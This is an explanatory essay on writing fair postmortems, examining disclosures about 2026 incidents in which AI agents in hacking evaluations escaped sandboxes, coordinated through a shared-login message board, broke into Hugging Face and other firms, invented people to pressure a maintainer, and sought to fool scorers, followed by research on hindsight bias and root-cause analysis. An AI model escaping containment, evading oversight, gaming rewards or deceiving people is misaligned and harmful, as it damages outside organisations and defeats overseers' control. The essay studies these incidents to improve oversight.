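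In a second post, Amazon wrote that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, that none had involved AI-written code, and that the cause in that case was "unrelated to AI". Two paragraphs later, it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because wrong advice that someone acted on is part of the cause. Amazon could have argued instead that the tool's part was small, or that the engineer should have checked the advice. The company was more forthcoming about its own systems, which it said had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

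The press accounts have weaknesses too, since they rely heavily on unnamed sources and leaked documents. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims about March. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the removal of a claim that nobody could support. Amazon's count covers a single week, whereas the deleted line reportedly covered several months, so both could be accurate.

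Amazon seems to have examined its own role more closely in internal discussions. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* describes an email saying that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes, though Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

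*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sharply critical commentary from Last Week in AWS, points out that AWS normally takes responsibility for its failures and does it well. The writer couldn't recall AWS publicly demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that Amazon was defending the reputation of its AI more than its own record of reliability.

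### OpenAI and the "outlier scenario"

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 is much more detailed than either of Amazon's posts, and it contains most of the evidence that critics have used against it. But a few phrases in the report summarise this evidence too favourably.

In one public account, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. OpenAI contributed to all three. It chose a benchmark whose creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. It trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. An internal team had also seen an agent using the message board in late May.

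Much the same conditions as in July had led agents to build the first message board in May, and they built another within about a day after OpenAI restarted its evaluations. OpenAI also reports that cheating, probing of its infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model.

Calling the behaviour "rare" is defensible for a single run. OpenAI found improvised communication in only a small share of its training, and most of the tens of thousands of agents it launched in July never joined the board. But a company that launches that many agents should expect to see rare behaviour regularly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the related objection that some tasks will always be impossible and developers want persistent models, so a safety plan has to work under both conditions.

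OpenAI also stresses that the research model "was not intended for release". This responds to customers who might ask whether the product they use could do the same, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, also took part. The research model's release status makes no difference to Hugging Face. If anything, it makes OpenAI's responsibility clearer, because no outside customer had configured the model or given it a task. It may matter legally, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that European reporting rules may not cover such a model.

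OpenAI's account also mentions a supplier, JFrog. OpenAI is right to say that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, but the first message board required no flaw. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to the package service, and they used it to leave files for each other. OpenAI acknowledges this in the report, although it wrote in an earlier section heading that such evaluations "were conducted in a secure environment".

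News coverage described some of the same facts more bluntly. OpenAI wrote that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* opens by saying that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Axios also highlighted OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. That finding makes "rogue" a poor word for what the agents did later.

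Other critics focused on what OpenAI had left out. Forlini noted that OpenAI didn't include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which matters because companies can adapt ExploitGym's standard prompts. OpenAI didn't respond when Fortune asked about this. Hugging Face's shorter postmortem included lines of code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's had no code and hardly any of the agents' actual messages. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'.

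The complaint about the models applies only to the technical report. In a companion post published the same day, OpenAI quoted many of the agents' messages and passages from their chains of thought. It was also franker about its own role, writing that the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, a difference from the report that Mowshowitz noticed, and that weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings "also contributed to this incident". Anyone who read only the 37-page report, presumably the more authoritative document, would have seen the weaker version.

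Neither document explains what OpenAI's staff were thinking. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response to such incidents separately. The outside investigators couldn't explain this either, because OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside their scope (METR, 2026). Readers therefore get many pages on why agents joined a message board but very little on why people who knew about the board let the work continue.

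### Anthropic's list of differences

Near the end of its July 30 post, Anthropic commends OpenAI for publishing its findings, then writes that its own incidents were "otherwise quite different". It gives four reasons. Anthropic found the break-ins through a proactive review. Its models used an open internet connection and didn't exploit a new flaw to escape. Anthropic considered the failure closer to a harness and operations problem than an alignment problem, a judgement it later revised. And its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real.

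The other three points are accurate but look less favourable alongside the rest of the post. The review was proactive in the sense that no victim had complained, but Anthropic began it because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest break-in dated from April. The open connection reflects better on the models than on the company, because Anthropic had relied on a barrier that didn't exist, whereas an unusual attack defeated OpenAI's barriers. The newest model stopped only after scanning roughly 9,000 targets and breaking into one company's application. Elsewhere in the post, but not in the list, Anthropic writes that this model went further than the company would want and that the incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

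The list also omits what the two companies had in common. Both ran hacking tests without the safeguards used in their public products and believed that their agents had no open route to the internet. Neither noticed at the time that agents were breaking into other organisations. Another AI company deciding whether to inspect its own tests would learn more from these similarities than from the differences.

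Still, unlike the factory staff whom Cook and Woods described, Anthropic treated OpenAI's incident as relevant to its own work before it wrote about the differences. It started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and urged other companies to carry out similar reviews. The distancing is therefore mostly in how Anthropic presented the result.

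### The UK AI Security Institute's account

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in late July. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

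AISI also sets out how its own choices contributed, although it could easily have blamed the models, which other organisations had built. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, its misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI doesn't use that mistake as an excuse, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

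AISI explains that it had considered the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Readers learn what AISI decided, why, and how its reasoning went out of date. Other testers can then check whether they are relying on a similar judgement, which they cannot do with an explanation like "a rare confluence of events".

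AISI's account also presents AISI favourably. It calls AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says the agents' conduct is exactly what AISI exists to uncover. But the exercise wasn't designed to look for this behaviour, and AISI found it when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The account also points out that AISI's settings were common practice in the field, and doesn't identify whose job it was to revisit the decision on internet access. AISI probably had less to lose from candour than the companies did, because it has no model to sell and evidence that models can be dangerous supports the case for its work.

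### In the companies' defence

These disclosures were largely voluntary, and a company interested only in finding a scapegoat would not have made them. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, when it might have been able to keep quiet. OpenAI published charts of misconduct rising during its own training, which outsiders could hardly have obtained without its help, and wrote in the companion post that the incident "should never have occurred". Forlini reports that METR said OpenAI had set "an excellent precedent" by handing over transcripts with the models' raw reasoning.

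Some of the outside causes were also real and important. Other companies use JFrog's Artifactory and needed to know about its flaws so they could install the fixes. Leaving JFrog out to look more contrite would have made OpenAI's account worse. Amazon, likewise, is entitled to correct a newspaper's errors.

OpenAI may also have had ordinary legal reasons for its cautious wording. By the time it published its report, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. A lawyer might well prefer "could" to "should" in that situation, but readers still need to know which word OpenAI believes is accurate.

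The defence is weakest for Amazon, which wrote both of its posts in reply to press reports, and strongest for the break-ins that Anthropic went looking for. But even a company that volunteers an account chooses what to include, and can give plenty of evidence about its models while saying little about its managers.

### A test for readers

Readers can check whether a report's author examined its own decisions as closely as everyone else's, even though they can rarely tell whether the report divided responsibility correctly. For each cause in the report, they can note who or what acted, when, with what information, and what the alternatives were. They can then check whether the report gives the same details about the author's decision behind that cause.

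The timeline at the end of OpenAI's technical report includes the company's repairs but none of its decisions to carry on. It records the agents' actions to the minute, such as reaching an outside website at 00:06 UTC on July 8. It also lists the opening of a security incident on July 5 and the rebuilding of the package service a few hours later. It omits the internal team's observation in late May, the on-call staff's advice in June that the evaluation could go on, and the restart on July 7. OpenAI calls the timeline a list of "key technical events", which may explain the gaps.

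The missing entries wouldn't have to name anyone. A blameless review could include "The manager who approved the restart knew about the compromised service but not about the message board." If nobody had clear authority over the restart, that would also be a finding.

An organisation could pass this test by examining its small mistakes at length and omitting a large one. Readers can partly guard against this by starting with the decisions someone must have made, whether or not the report mentions them. In any test of an AI agent, somebody chose the task, set the agent's permissions, decided who would watch it and let the run continue.

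## Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Investigators judge the decisions behind an incident after learning how it turned out. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Two weeks later, agents in evaluations of the same kind broke into Hugging Face. Knowing about the break-in makes it hard not to conclude that the staff were wrong. Perhaps they were, but that knowledge also makes it hard to judge their advice fairly.

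Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was, which distorts a postmortem's account of what people knew. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew, which distorts the postmortem's judgment of what people did. For example, a reader with hindsight bias thinks the on-call staff should have seen a break-in coming. Another reader may accept that they couldn't have seen it coming but still think less of them because it happened, which is outcome bias.

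### Experiments on hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first direct tests of hindsight bias, described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending. Four other groups each read a different one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated, based on the passage, how likely each ending had been.

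Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 33.8 per cent chance of winning on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57.2 per cent. Similarly, students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4 per cent chance, compared with 21.3 per cent from students who didn't know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and endings, and in every one the students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher chance, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

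The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. This should worry anyone who writes incident timelines, because they choose the facts that seem relevant.

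Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, but their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. Another group guessed the answers of students who hadn't known the ending, and their guesses were too high by 8.7 points. This task is close to what an investigator does when reconstructing an engineer's view of an alert.

People misremember their own predictions in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results were. Afterwards, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to results they believed had happened. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) treats such memory errors as one part of the bias, alongside the belief that the event was objectively likely and the belief that one could have predicted it.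 An engineer who speaks freely under a blameless policy may therefore still give an inaccurate account of what the alert seemed to mean, so messages the engineer wrote on the day are better evidence.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 people, and two failures, including one from 2025. The wider literature is more consistent, though the average effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations.

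These two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that the typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Both reviews found stronger effects for general-knowledge questions than for other material. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias might change no one's decisions on some tasks, and the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people on others.

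A modest shift matters most when a decision depends on a threshold, as it does in a negligence trial. Roese and Vohs note that many countries' laws allow a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They played 76 Stanford students half an hour of recorded testimony about a city with a new drawbridge. Debris could catch under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage.

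The students had to apply a rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires a precaution when it costs less than the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting before the first winter, and 24 per cent of them voted to hire. Another group heard the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57.7 per cent found the city negligent for not hiring. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have gone, and 56.0 per cent of them found the city negligent.

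The groups were small, and a trial may put people in a more blaming mood than a planning meeting does. But the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood. The Jury Expert describes a similar study of a rail accident, in which people put the probability of an accident at 0.34 beforehand and 0.59 afterwards.

### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by telling participants the odds, so that learning the outcome would not change their estimate of the risk. In their first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. The operation would probably add years to his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect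 and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

The average gap across matched pairs of cases was 0.70. The students rated the successful case higher in 44 per cent of pairs and the failure higher in 9 per cent. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count when rating a decision, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

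A later experiment used gambles, so nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had overlooked something. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In another experiment, students expected doctors to be less competent in future if their patients had fared badly, although the students knew that other staff carried out the procedures. A manager deciding who should stay on the on-call rota could easily make the same mistake. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the effect again.

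Professional experience doesn't seem to protect reviewers from outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each real case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28.

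These doctors were doing nearly the same task as incident reviewers, and they judged identical care to be worse when the patient had a worse outcome. The study doesn't show whether hindsight bias or outcome bias influenced them, because the doctors didn't estimate the odds of injury.

### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce hindsight bias have failed. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies in which it didn't help to ask people to try harder, make the task matter to them personally, pay them for unbiased answers or warn them about the bias. Some studies had partial success when people had to write down reasons why events might have turned out differently. The judge in the flood trial only asked jurors to think of alternatives, which may explain why the instruction did so little. Even the better methods deserve caution, because Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller overall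 in studies that tried to reduce it.

According to Fischhoff, warnings about hindsight bias fail because people fit an outcome into their understanding of an event as soon as they hear it, without noticing any change. People who are warned must then correct for a change they can't detect, without knowing how large it is. Baron and Hershey also found that students could be biased by outcomes even when they sincerely believed outcomes shouldn't count. A sentence in a postmortem acknowledging the danger of hindsight is therefore weak evidence that its writers avoided the bias.

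Keeping the outcome from the reviewers is more promising. A commentary on PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, recommends this for reviews of diagnostic errors, along with an independent panel that assesses the process of care in a structured way. The substitution test on the June alert already works only if the engineers who take it don't know what happened next. OpenAI could make the test fairer by mixing in nine old alerts that didn't lead to incidents, because engineers who receive a single alert will guess that it ended badly. After a famous incident, engineers who don't recognise the case may be hard to find.

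### When an outcome is evidence

Some philosophers think this research has been too hard on hindsight. Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), argues that someone who learns that an event happened should often become more confident that the earlier evidence pointed to it. The argument needs only the premise that evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. If S is how strongly an engineer's evidence supported the claim that a run was dangerous, and H is the fact that it was dangerous, then a reasonable reviewer's expectation of S should rise on learning H:

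E(S | H) > E(S)

One reason is that reviewers rarely have all the evidence. A railway worker notices things about a stretch of track that are not recorded in the case file, and a derailment is evidence that some of them were worrying. The other reason is that people can misread evidence even when they have all of it. Hedden imagines someone who has half forgotten a statistical formula and can't tell whether the data give a person exposed to a chemical a 99.9 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of cancer. If the exposed person then develops cancer, the higher figure is probably the right reading of the data.

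Kevin Dorst's *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* extends the argument to memory. Suppose an engineer can't recall whether they put the risk of a break-in at 10 or 30 per cent, and thinks each equally likely. Their best guess at their earlier estimate is 20 per cent. If the engineer's estimates are generally accurate, break-ins are three times as common after a 30 per cent estimate as after a 10 per cent one. So once a break-in happens, there is a 75 per cent chance that the estimate was 30, and the engineer's best guess should rise to 25 per cent. This shift is rational, but the result is still a guess, whereas a message from the day recording the estimate would show which figure they gave.

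Outcomes can be evidence of carelessness in the same way. Suppose that 10 per cent of decisions of some type are careless, and that bad outcomes follow 50 per cent of careless decisions and 5 per cent of careful ones. Among 1,000 decisions, 100 are careless, and 50 of those end badly. The other 900 are careful, and 45 of those end badly. That makes 95 bad outcomes, of which 50 followed a careless decision:

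(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 ≈ 0.53

A bad outcome raises the probability that a person was careless from 10 to about 53 per cent. That is easily enough to justify an investigation, so it makes sense to consider outcomes when choosing which cases to review. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that someone was careless, since 45 of the 95 people with bad outcomes had been careful.

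The result also depends on how much more often careless decisions end badly than careful ones. If bad outcomes followed 40 per cent of careful decisions instead of 5 per cent, a bad outcome would raise the probability of carelessness only to about 12 per cent. The harm from an agent incident often depends on flaws that nobody has found yet and on what thousands of agents happen to try, so the true figures may be closer to this second case. If the severity of the harm depends only on chance, it is not evidence of carelessness.

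In the same calculation, half of the 100 careless decisions ended well, so a company that reviews only its disasters would not examine them. Baron and Hershey similarly note that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that succeeded.

Hedden's argument is a weaker defence of the people in the experiments on outcome bias. Those students knew the odds of the operation and the roulette wheel, so they could learn nothing about the choice from the result. Dorst accepts that a hindsight shift isn't rational when someone knows exactly what their earlier judgement was, for instance because the objective odds were clear. Fischhoff allowed that people can learn from outcomes, though he doubted that this explained his results. His students couldn't have known that he had assigned the endings at random, so some of their shift may have been reasonable even though it made their answers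 less accurate. Hedden doesn't claim that people shift by the right amount.

Hedden suspects that hiding outcomes from jurors may make their judgements worse. Reviewers can get most of the benefit of both hiding and knowing the outcome by first assessing the decision without knowing the outcome and recording their assessment. They then learn the outcome, and may change their assessment only if they can name something they missed. If the break-in prompts them to reread the alert and they find a line that should have worried anyone, that finding is sound. If they find nothing new, their only reason to fault the staff is the outcome.

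### The decision of June 27

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting port sweeps, which are attempts to find open connections on a network. To judge the advice that followed, a reader has to separate what was true that day from what the responders knew. OpenAI's technical report contains much of the necessary information, but it is spread across several sections.

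| Fact | True from | When OpenAI's staff learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are sweeping ports in the research network | By June 27 | June 27 |
| The activity comes from an ExploitGym evaluation | By June 27 | June 27 |
| Agents are using the package service as a message board | May 13 | One team saw an agent using it in late May; the leaders of incident response were still unaware on July 5–6 |
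| Agents have administrator control of the package service | June 26 | July 5 |
| Agents have broken into Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 |

It isn't clear what the responders knew about the message board. OpenAI writes that they linked the activity to an evaluation "using Artifactory as an improvised message board and a network pivot". A pivot is a machine that an intruder uses to reach other machines. If the responders understood on June 27 that Artifactory was being used this way, they knew that agents had turned a shared service into a way to move around the company's network. Letting the run continue would then be hard to defend, even if it had caused no harm.

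But OpenAI wrote that description in August, so it may reflect what the company had learned by then. On the day, the responders may have seen only the suspicious traffic that a hacking test normally produces. In that case, continuing looks much more reasonable, although knowing the traffic's source didn't show that it was contained. The leaders' ignorance in July fits either version, since the responders may never have identified the board or may have failed to pass the information on. Whether any criticism is fair depends on which version is right, and OpenAI could settle that by publishing what the responders wrote on June 27.

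The word "missed" in Axios' report poorly describes June 27, when staff noticed the alert, investigated it and made a choice. The article also lists only signs that turned out to matter. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal is one of many, and the others turn out not to matter. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts its staff handled that month, so neither critics nor defenders can tell how much this one stood out.

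OpenAI's sentence about the early signals begins "With the benefit of hindsight". This might mean that the signals became meaningful only after the break-in, in which case the staff made no mistake and OpenAI needs better ways to detect trouble. Or it might mean that the signals were clear enough at the time, in which case OpenAI needs to change who can stop a run and what they must do when they see such a signal. The phrase suggests the first reading without committing OpenAI to it. It also lets OpenAI avoid saying what the signals were, who had them, and what response it has in mind.

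A better account would describe the decision before its outcome, as in the example below. The details in italics are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

> On June 27, a monitoring tool reported port sweeps in the research network. Responders traced them to an ExploitGym evaluation. *Hacking tests had set off the same alert 30 times since January without causing harm.* The responders had not discovered that agents controlled the package service. *They considered stopping the run, which would have lost two days of results, and disconnecting the package service, which would have interrupted other teams.* They advised that stopping was not required, *because they had seen no traffic leave the research network. Nobody checked whether the agents had gained new permissions, and the response guide did not ask them to.*

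The invented final sentence describes a serious gap without relying on anything that happened in July. Details like these should come from logs and messages where possible, because people's memories will have changed. The outcome can follow in a separate paragraph that notes which facts were discovered later.

Certain phrases can signal hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot wording likely to bias a reader, lists "it was inevitable" and "they should have known" as signals, along with citing early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty at the time. Its example of acceptable writing describes how analysts disagreed beforehand, then adds that events proved the critics right. A postmortem may still conclude that someone should have known, provided it shows what information they had at the time.

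### Judging the policy

Staff need a policy for alerts they handle routinely, and a single outcome is a poor test of a policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI's staff see 400 alerts like this a year and two precede serious harm. Someone who lets every run continue will be right 398 times. A postmortem on one of the two failures would make that person look negligent, while a count of successes would make them look nearly perfect. Neither is enough to judge whether letting all 400 runs continue is a good policy.

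The chance of serious harm is 2 in 400, or 1 in 200. If stopping a run would prevent the harm, Hand's rule favours stopping all 400 when a serious incident costs more than roughly 200 times as much as a stop. If a stop costs $10,000, the break-even point is about $2 million an incident. The cost of an incident must include other companies' losses as well as OpenAI's, since Hugging Face bore much of the harm in July.

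Engineers usually have more than two options. For example, a quick check could show whether agents have gained access to anything outside their own sandbox. If the check flags 40 of the 400 alerts, including both dangerous ones, each flagged alert has a 5 per cent chance of leading to serious harm. Stopping only those runs is worthwhile if an incident costs more than $200,000 (20 times the cost of a stop), plus a little for the checks. A postmortem that recommends the check improves the handling of every later alert, while criticising the engineer on duty may only make the next engineer nervous.

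This reasoning depends on which alerts count as similar. If the responders knew that agents were using the package service to move through the network, the right comparison may be with a handful of alerts instead of 400, and the danger per alert would be much higher. Past rates also go out of date. A harmless record with weaker models is little evidence about how a more capable one will behave, as AISI found when it failed to revisit its judgement about internet access. A postmortem should therefore state how many similar alerts there were, what made them similar and which models produced them. The same questions apply to the repairs of July 5 and 6, which agents got round within days.

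### Hindsight in language models

Investigators now use language models to do much of their reading, and these models have related weaknesses. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites earlier work in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. The paper's own experiment concerns outcome bias and resembles writing a postmortem, because the models had to draw a lesson from a single run.

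The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools and a log of how often each tool had worked. The better tool succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 per cent. In the key condition, an agent sensibly chose the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

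Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time. When they received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, they did so only 0.4 per cent of the time, although they still knew about the failure. The written lesson therefore caused most of the worse choices. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. This fits Hedden's argument, since without that statement a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had developed a fault.

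Nakayashiki also tested two remedies. Telling the writer to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand cut the rate to 7.5 per cent. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing the writer to say that nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1 per cent. Postmortem templates that require a corrective action every time may lead people to make the same mistake. Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect, while the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed at most a small one. The tasks were artificial and offered only two choices, so the rates may be different in real investigations.

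A model may also underestimate how hard a problem looked at the time. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compares ten models on medical diagnosis. When the models had to choose which evidence to request, they reached the right diagnosis in 33.1 per cent of cases after three requests. Given the same amount of evidence drawn from the finished record, they were right in 73.5 per cent. The models had different evidence in the two conditions, so this isn't hindsight bias in Fischhoff's sense. But a model that reads a complete incident file is also in the easier position, so even if it finds the danger obvious, its confidence is weak evidence of what a responder could have worked out from one alert.

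Even if investigators remove the outcome from the file, a model may know it from its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often contain both an event and its consequences, so a model may "predict" a result it has already seen. A model trained on news from after July 2026 may recognise the Hugging Face incident from the alert alone. For a blind review of June 27, investigators would need a model whose training data end before the disclosures. They should also withhold earlier reviewers' conclusions, since an AI judge in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) marked a successful run as failed after reading a false verdict, even though it had checked the evidence itself.

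## Root causes and contributing factors

In its August accounts of the July break-in, OpenAI mentions a shared login, unknown flaws in a supplier's software, tasks that may be impossible, a very persistent model, training that sometimes rewarded cheating, and warnings that didn't reach the leaders of incident response. All of these seem to have mattered. Each suggests a different fix, so a company that settles on one cause may leave the others in place.

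A root cause is the one underlying cause that supposedly explains an incident and would prevent a recurrence if removed. A contributing factor is any condition that made the incident possible, likelier or worse. "Root cause analysis" is a looser term for methods that look for either. Engineers first developed these methods for industrial accidents, according to *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency. Hospitals now use more than 40 versions, according to *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* (2023).

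### The but-for test

Lawyers and engineers often count a condition as a cause if the outcome would not have happened "but for" that condition. Google's fictional Shakespeare outage required both the software leak and the surge of searches, so both count as causes under this test.

The test of whether an incident would have happened without a given factor is too broad to identify a root cause. For example, the July break-in would not have happened if nobody had founded Hugging Face or invented language models, but neither fact belongs in a postmortem.

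It can also exclude real causes. The standard example is a house in the path of two fires, either of which would have destroyed it. Without the first fire the house still burns, and the same is true of the second, so neither fire passes the test. This can happen in a sandbox too. Suppose that agents try to get out (M), and that different agents find two open routes to the internet, A and B, at about the same time:

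escape = M and (A or B)

The but-for test counts a factor as a cause only if the incident would not have happened without it. The agents' behaviour passes this test, because without it none of them would have escaped. Neither network route passes, because with one closed the agents would still have got out through the other. An investigator who relied on this test alone would blame the model and clear the network.

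Richard Wright, an American legal scholar, developed a better test in 1985. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. M and A together were enough, but M alone was not, so route A was a cause. Route B was a cause for the same reason. Investigators therefore need to test combinations of conditions, because an engineer who closes only route A fixes a real fault but does not prevent the next escape.

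With agents, investigators also have to account for chance. Suppose an agent crosses a boundary in 20 of 100 reruns with a certain instruction and in 5 of 100 without it. Investigators can't tell whether any particular crossing depended on the instruction, but if the instruction never deters the agent, about 15 of the 20 crossings depended on it. The instruction is a contributing factor, though removing it would still leave about five crossings in every 100 runs.

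### Five whys, asked twice

The simplest way to look for a root cause is to keep asking why. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, explained the "five whys" with a machine that had stopped. It stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload happened because a bearing was short of oil, and the bearing was short of oil because the oil pump was drawing too little. The pump was drawing too little because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because the pump had no filter to keep out metal scraps. Replacing the fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but fitting a filter dealt with the underlying problem.

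The "5 whys" method suits Ohno's machine because each fault has one main cause and a mechanic can check each answer by looking. It has since spread to much messier problems, such as investigating harm to patients. Card (2016) points out in *The problem with '5 whys'* that the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote it for this use, but that its popularity doesn't rest on evidence that it works.

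An investigator could honestly apply it to the Hugging Face break-in in at least two ways. The first chain follows the message board:

1. Why did agents break into Hugging Face? They had pooled credentials and tools on a message board.
2. Why did agents that OpenAI meant to work separately have a message board? One of them set it up in the package service on July 8.
3. Why did the agent try that? Its model had trained during a period when earlier agents were using a board there.
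4. Why could the earlier agents use one? They could leave files in the service for agents in other runs to find.
5. Why could they do that? OpenAI had given many runs the same login.

The second chain follows the agents' aims:

1. Why did agents break into Hugging Face? They wanted solutions to their tasks, and later a way to make the scorer accept flags they had not earned.
2. Why didn't they earn the flags? Nearly all the tasks they discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved.
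3. Why didn't they give up? The research model rarely gave up, and the longer agents worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods.
4. Why did they turn to forbidden methods? Cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the model.
5. Why had it? Training sometimes rewarded it.

The two causal chains need separate repairs because fixing one root cause leaves the other in place. The first chain ends in shared credentials, which the network team can fix, such as by giving each run a separate login. The second ends in training that rewarded cheating, which the training team can fix, for instance with better scoring.

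The evidence for the links varies in strength. In the second chain, OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 unsolved ones, which made up 22 per cent of the benchmark. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI also gives examples of training that rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a reward. But OpenAI says only that this training "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

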